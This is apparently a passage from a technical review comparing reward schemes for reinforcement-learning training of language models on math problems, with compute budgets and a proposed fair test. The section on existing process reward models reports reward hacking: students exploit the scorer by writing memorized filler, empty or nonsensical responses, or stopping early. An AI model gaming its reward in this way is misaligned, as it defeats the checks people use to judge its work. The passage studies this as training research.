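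The Monte Carlo reward samples four continuations from each of five fixed positions in a response, or 20 per response. A continuation is on average about half as long as a full response, so the 20 together are about as long as ten responses. Continuations therefore make up about 10 of every 11 tokens, and the trainer discards them after checking their answers. With 12.25 million tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B could be updated 584 times using a final-answer reward but only 50 times using the Monte Carlo reward.

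After the same number of updates, the Monte Carlo reward led by 1.5 points on MATH. At equal tokens, it trailed by 14.3. Singh and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 12 new random seeds and varied the number of continuations. The differences are in percentage points of accuracy, relative to the final-answer reward:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
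|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 0% | 599 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller when measured by training time because the student never trains on the continuations and can generate many of them at once. A run with four continuations per cut used up its tokens in 491 seconds on an H200 GPU. The final-answer run took 1,552 seconds, including 940 for updates. At 491 seconds, the final-answer student was still 7.8 points ahead.

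A 380-token limit on responses inflated these gaps. It left about three-quarters of the untrained student's attempts unfinished, so every student was partly learning to finish in time, and the final-answer student had many more updates to learn this. By the end of training, it left 22% of its responses unfinished, compared with 67% for the student with four continuations per cut. With a 768-token limit, the gap at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. The Monte Carlo reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K, with three seeds each.

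Researchers can vet a reward with less compute by checking, on a fixed batch, how closely its update points in the direction that raises accuracy. By one such measure, the Monte Carlo reward is 1.56 times as efficient as a final-answer reward per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token measure ranked the three versions correctly. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for the five rewards they checked, an error as large as many of the gains researchers hope to detect.

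### Making the scores cheaper

The comparisons at equal training time stopped when the faster method ran out of tokens. To find out whether a step reward would catch up later, Singh and colleagues gave four variants as much time as the final-answer reward needed to use its full token budget, which was 1.29 hours on an A100 GPU. They used the 768-token limit and eight seeds:

| Variant | Difference from final-answer reward |
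|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 |
| Four continuations, four optimizer steps per batch | −1.1 |
| Two continuations, with training on them too | −5.2 |

The result for one continuation is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +0.5. Training on the continuations uses every token, but it raised update time from 6 to 45 seconds per iteration.

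The third variant adapts VinePPO, which also scores steps by sampling continuations. Its developers reported that VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time and outperformed GRPO. They sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. The results in the table come from a simpler version trained with a different recipe, so they don't refute the original claim.

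A learned critic needs no continuations because it predicts the chance of success from the student's internal activations. Singh and colleagues tested two versions on 24 seeds. At equal tokens, one finished 0.4 points behind the final-answer reward and the other 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time both trailed the final-answer reward, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

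### Using a process reward model that already exists

A ready-made PRM scores the student's response without generating any tokens, but the student can learn to exploit it. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the scores of a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM, using a version of GRPO with step-level credit. Accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for the final-answer reward. The student stopped putting its answers in the required box, but the checker also accepted the last number in an unboxed response, so formatting alone doesn't explain the collapse. Adding the final-answer reward to the PRM's scores didn't prevent the collapse. When they used the PRM's scores only as a baseline to subtract from the final-answer reward, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO. These were pilot runs with three seeds.

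Other papers report similar failures. In *PAPO* (2026), responses grew longer, then accuracy collapsed, and the student eventually wrote memorized filler that the PRM scored highly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes students that learned to write empty or nonsensical responses, or to stop after one step. Multiplying the PRM's score by the final-answer reward avoided the collapse in *PAPO*, but accuracy stayed close to that of the final-answer reward alone. Multiplication also gives every wrong response zero, so it can't help with groups in which every attempt fails. VeriGate's gate uses the PRM's scores only in those groups, so it suits hard problems better.

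Using the step reward only early in training can reduce both the risk and the computation needed. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with a fixed weight on the step reward. After about 30 updates, the agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the final-answer reward alone. On a fourth type, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141 instead of 0.050. Once the weight reaches zero, the trainer can stop computing the step scores.

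In *Step-GRPO* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student using a frozen PRM of the same size, combining the PRM's step scores into one reward per response. They estimate that this training cost $38, and report that the student solved 36.7% of AIME 2024, up from 28.7%. The $38 doesn't include the cost of making the PRM, which someone else had already trained. They compare this run with baselines that cost over $1,000, but those used different data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the step scores.

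### Choosing better prompts

A trainer can also spend extra computation on choosing problems. Singh and colleagues tested a filter that draws 24 candidate problems for each update and predicts the student's chance of solving each one. It keeps the six whose predicted chance is closest to 50% and adds two others at random. To make the predictions, the student has to process each problem but doesn't generate any text.

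The filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B when token counts were equal, and by 1.0 and 0.5 points when training times were equal. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates did not produce these gains. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. The filter tended to help when the student was likely to fail more than half of the candidates, and this rule correctly predicted five of six later results.

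The filter works partly by avoiding hard problems. On Qwen3-0.6B, it reduced the share of groups in which every answer was wrong from 36% to 24%. When Singh and colleagues had the filter target problems with a predicted success rate of 25%, the gain disappeared on both models. Dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when compared at the same number of tokens. *DAPO* had reported a large gain from dynamic sampling, but its comparison did not count the groups the method discarded.

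Even the filter's small gains mostly disappeared against a better-tuned baseline. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B raised accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as the filter did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the rate doubled throughout training lowered accuracy by about three points, but starting at the doubled rate and lowering it steadily to zero brought GRPO within half a point of the filter. The filter's lead on Qwen3-0.6B also shrank from 1.9 to 0.5 points when both students trained for twice as long.

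### A budget for each kind of reward

The Monte Carlo results don't carry over directly to expert traces. Text matching requires no continuations, and neither does the program that scored calculations on GSM8K for Palandye and colleagues. Other methods that use an expert replace continuations with different costs. The budget below follows one problem through one pass of training under these assumptions:

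- A complete response has five steps and 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, and a group has eight rollouts.
- In text matching, as in SRL, the student writes 200 tokens for each of the four prompts that come from a five-step solution.
- A judge reads each response next to a 1,000-token expert solution and writes 100 tokens.
- A learned classifier reads each response once to score it. It then trains on all eight, plus the expert's solution and one corrupted copy.
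- A live expert follows ActionOPD, with four student responses and three expert responses per step, each 200 tokens long. The matcher makes up to 12 comparisons per step and reads two 50-token actions for each.
- The trainer keeps every group, and the budget leaves out the tokens in the prompts.

| Reward | Student writes | Other models write | Other models read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
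| Monte Carlo, four continuations at five cuts | 88,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing PRM, or an expert that scores each token | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Text matching | 6,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge with an expert solution | 8,000 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Learned classifier | 8,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Live expert that proposes actions | 4,000 | 3,000 | Up to 6,000 |

Text matching, the judge and the classifier also need an expert trace. If the expert writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and solution, and another model writes 1,000 more to divide the solution into steps, the trace takes 6,000 tokens, or an average of 600 per pass over ten passes through the data. If the expert needs five attempts to solve the problem, the average rises to 2,600.

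The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a 72-billion-parameter judge uses about nine times as much per token as an 8-billion-parameter student. The judge's 16,800 tokens take as much computation as about 151,000 student tokens, which is more than the student generates for the Monte Carlo reward. The difference in time would be smaller because models read text faster than they write it. Even so, a trainer should probably try a small judge first.

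A live expert's answers are also harder to reuse than a fixed trace, because the student reaches new situations as it improves. Yuan and colleagues compared their methods after the same number of training steps, not the same number of tokens. The expert completed each task four times for the SFT baseline and gave three responses at each step for ActionOPD. If the tasks and responses were equally long, it wrote only a quarter less for ActionOPD. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra tokens needed to sample continuations by estimating where following the expert would help the current student from ordinary rollouts and their final rewards.

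Discarded groups can change the budget more than any of these choices. With a final-answer reward, a trainer who keeps only mixed groups pays for every group in which all the answers agree. These are the tokens needed, on average, to get one group that produces an update:

| Student's success rate | Tokens per useful group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8,100 |
| 10% | 14,000 |
| 1% | 104,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

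Text matching uses 1,600 tokens per group before filtering. Even if SRL's filter discarded nine groups in ten, a useful group would take 16,000 tokens, far fewer than with the final-answer reward at a success rate of 1%. Deng and colleagues don't report how many groups their filter discards. An update that moves the student towards the expert's text may improve accuracy less than one that reinforces a correct answer, so using fewer tokens per update doesn't settle which method improves accuracy more for the same total number of tokens.

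The problems in Singh and colleagues' study were much easier than this. With a final-answer reward on MATH levels 3 to 5, half of Qwen3-0.6B's groups contained both right and wrong answers. The study's results are good evidence against spending tokens on continuations when final-answer rewards already work, but they provide little evidence either way for problems the student almost never solves.

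### A fair test of expert traces

No published experiment seems to have compared a step reward based on expert traces with a final-answer reward at equal compute. Sang and colleagues' comparison of distillation and GRPO comes close, but their expert scored individual tokens rather than steps.

Deng and colleagues also trained a model on the same traces with R3, which gives the student partial expert solutions but no step reward. R3's seven scores average 26.6, compared with 26.9 for SRL and 24.5 for RLVR. Most of SRL's advantage over RLVR could therefore come from showing the student partial solutions, with the similarity score adding little.

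A fair test would start each method from the same student and give them all the same problems. The methods that use expert traces would also share the same traces. The main comparisons would be:

1. GRPO with a final-answer reward and a tuned learning rate.
2. SFT on the traces, followed by GRPO.
3. R3 on the same traces.
4. The step reward, followed by GRPO.
5. The same as the fourth, but with each student step scored against an expert step from a different problem.

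The last condition would measure how much of the gain comes from learning the format. Every run would stop at the same token budget, which would include tokens from discarded groups and the expert's tokens weighted by model size. The researchers would also report GPU-hours and continue some runs to twice the budget to see whether the slower runs catch up.

Several seeds are essential because the likely differences are small. In one study, Singh and colleagues calculated that 24 seeds gave them an 86% chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 points. Detecting a three-point difference would take far fewer seeds. They also recommend rewarding only answers in the required format, because some student models drifted from it when the checker was lenient. Requiring the format stopped the drift without lowering accuracy.

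Evaluations should report results separately for problems the student sometimes solves before training and those it never solves in, say, 64 attempts. If a step reward helps only with the second kind, an average over all problems could hide the benefit, and a trainer could save money by collecting traces for those problems alone.
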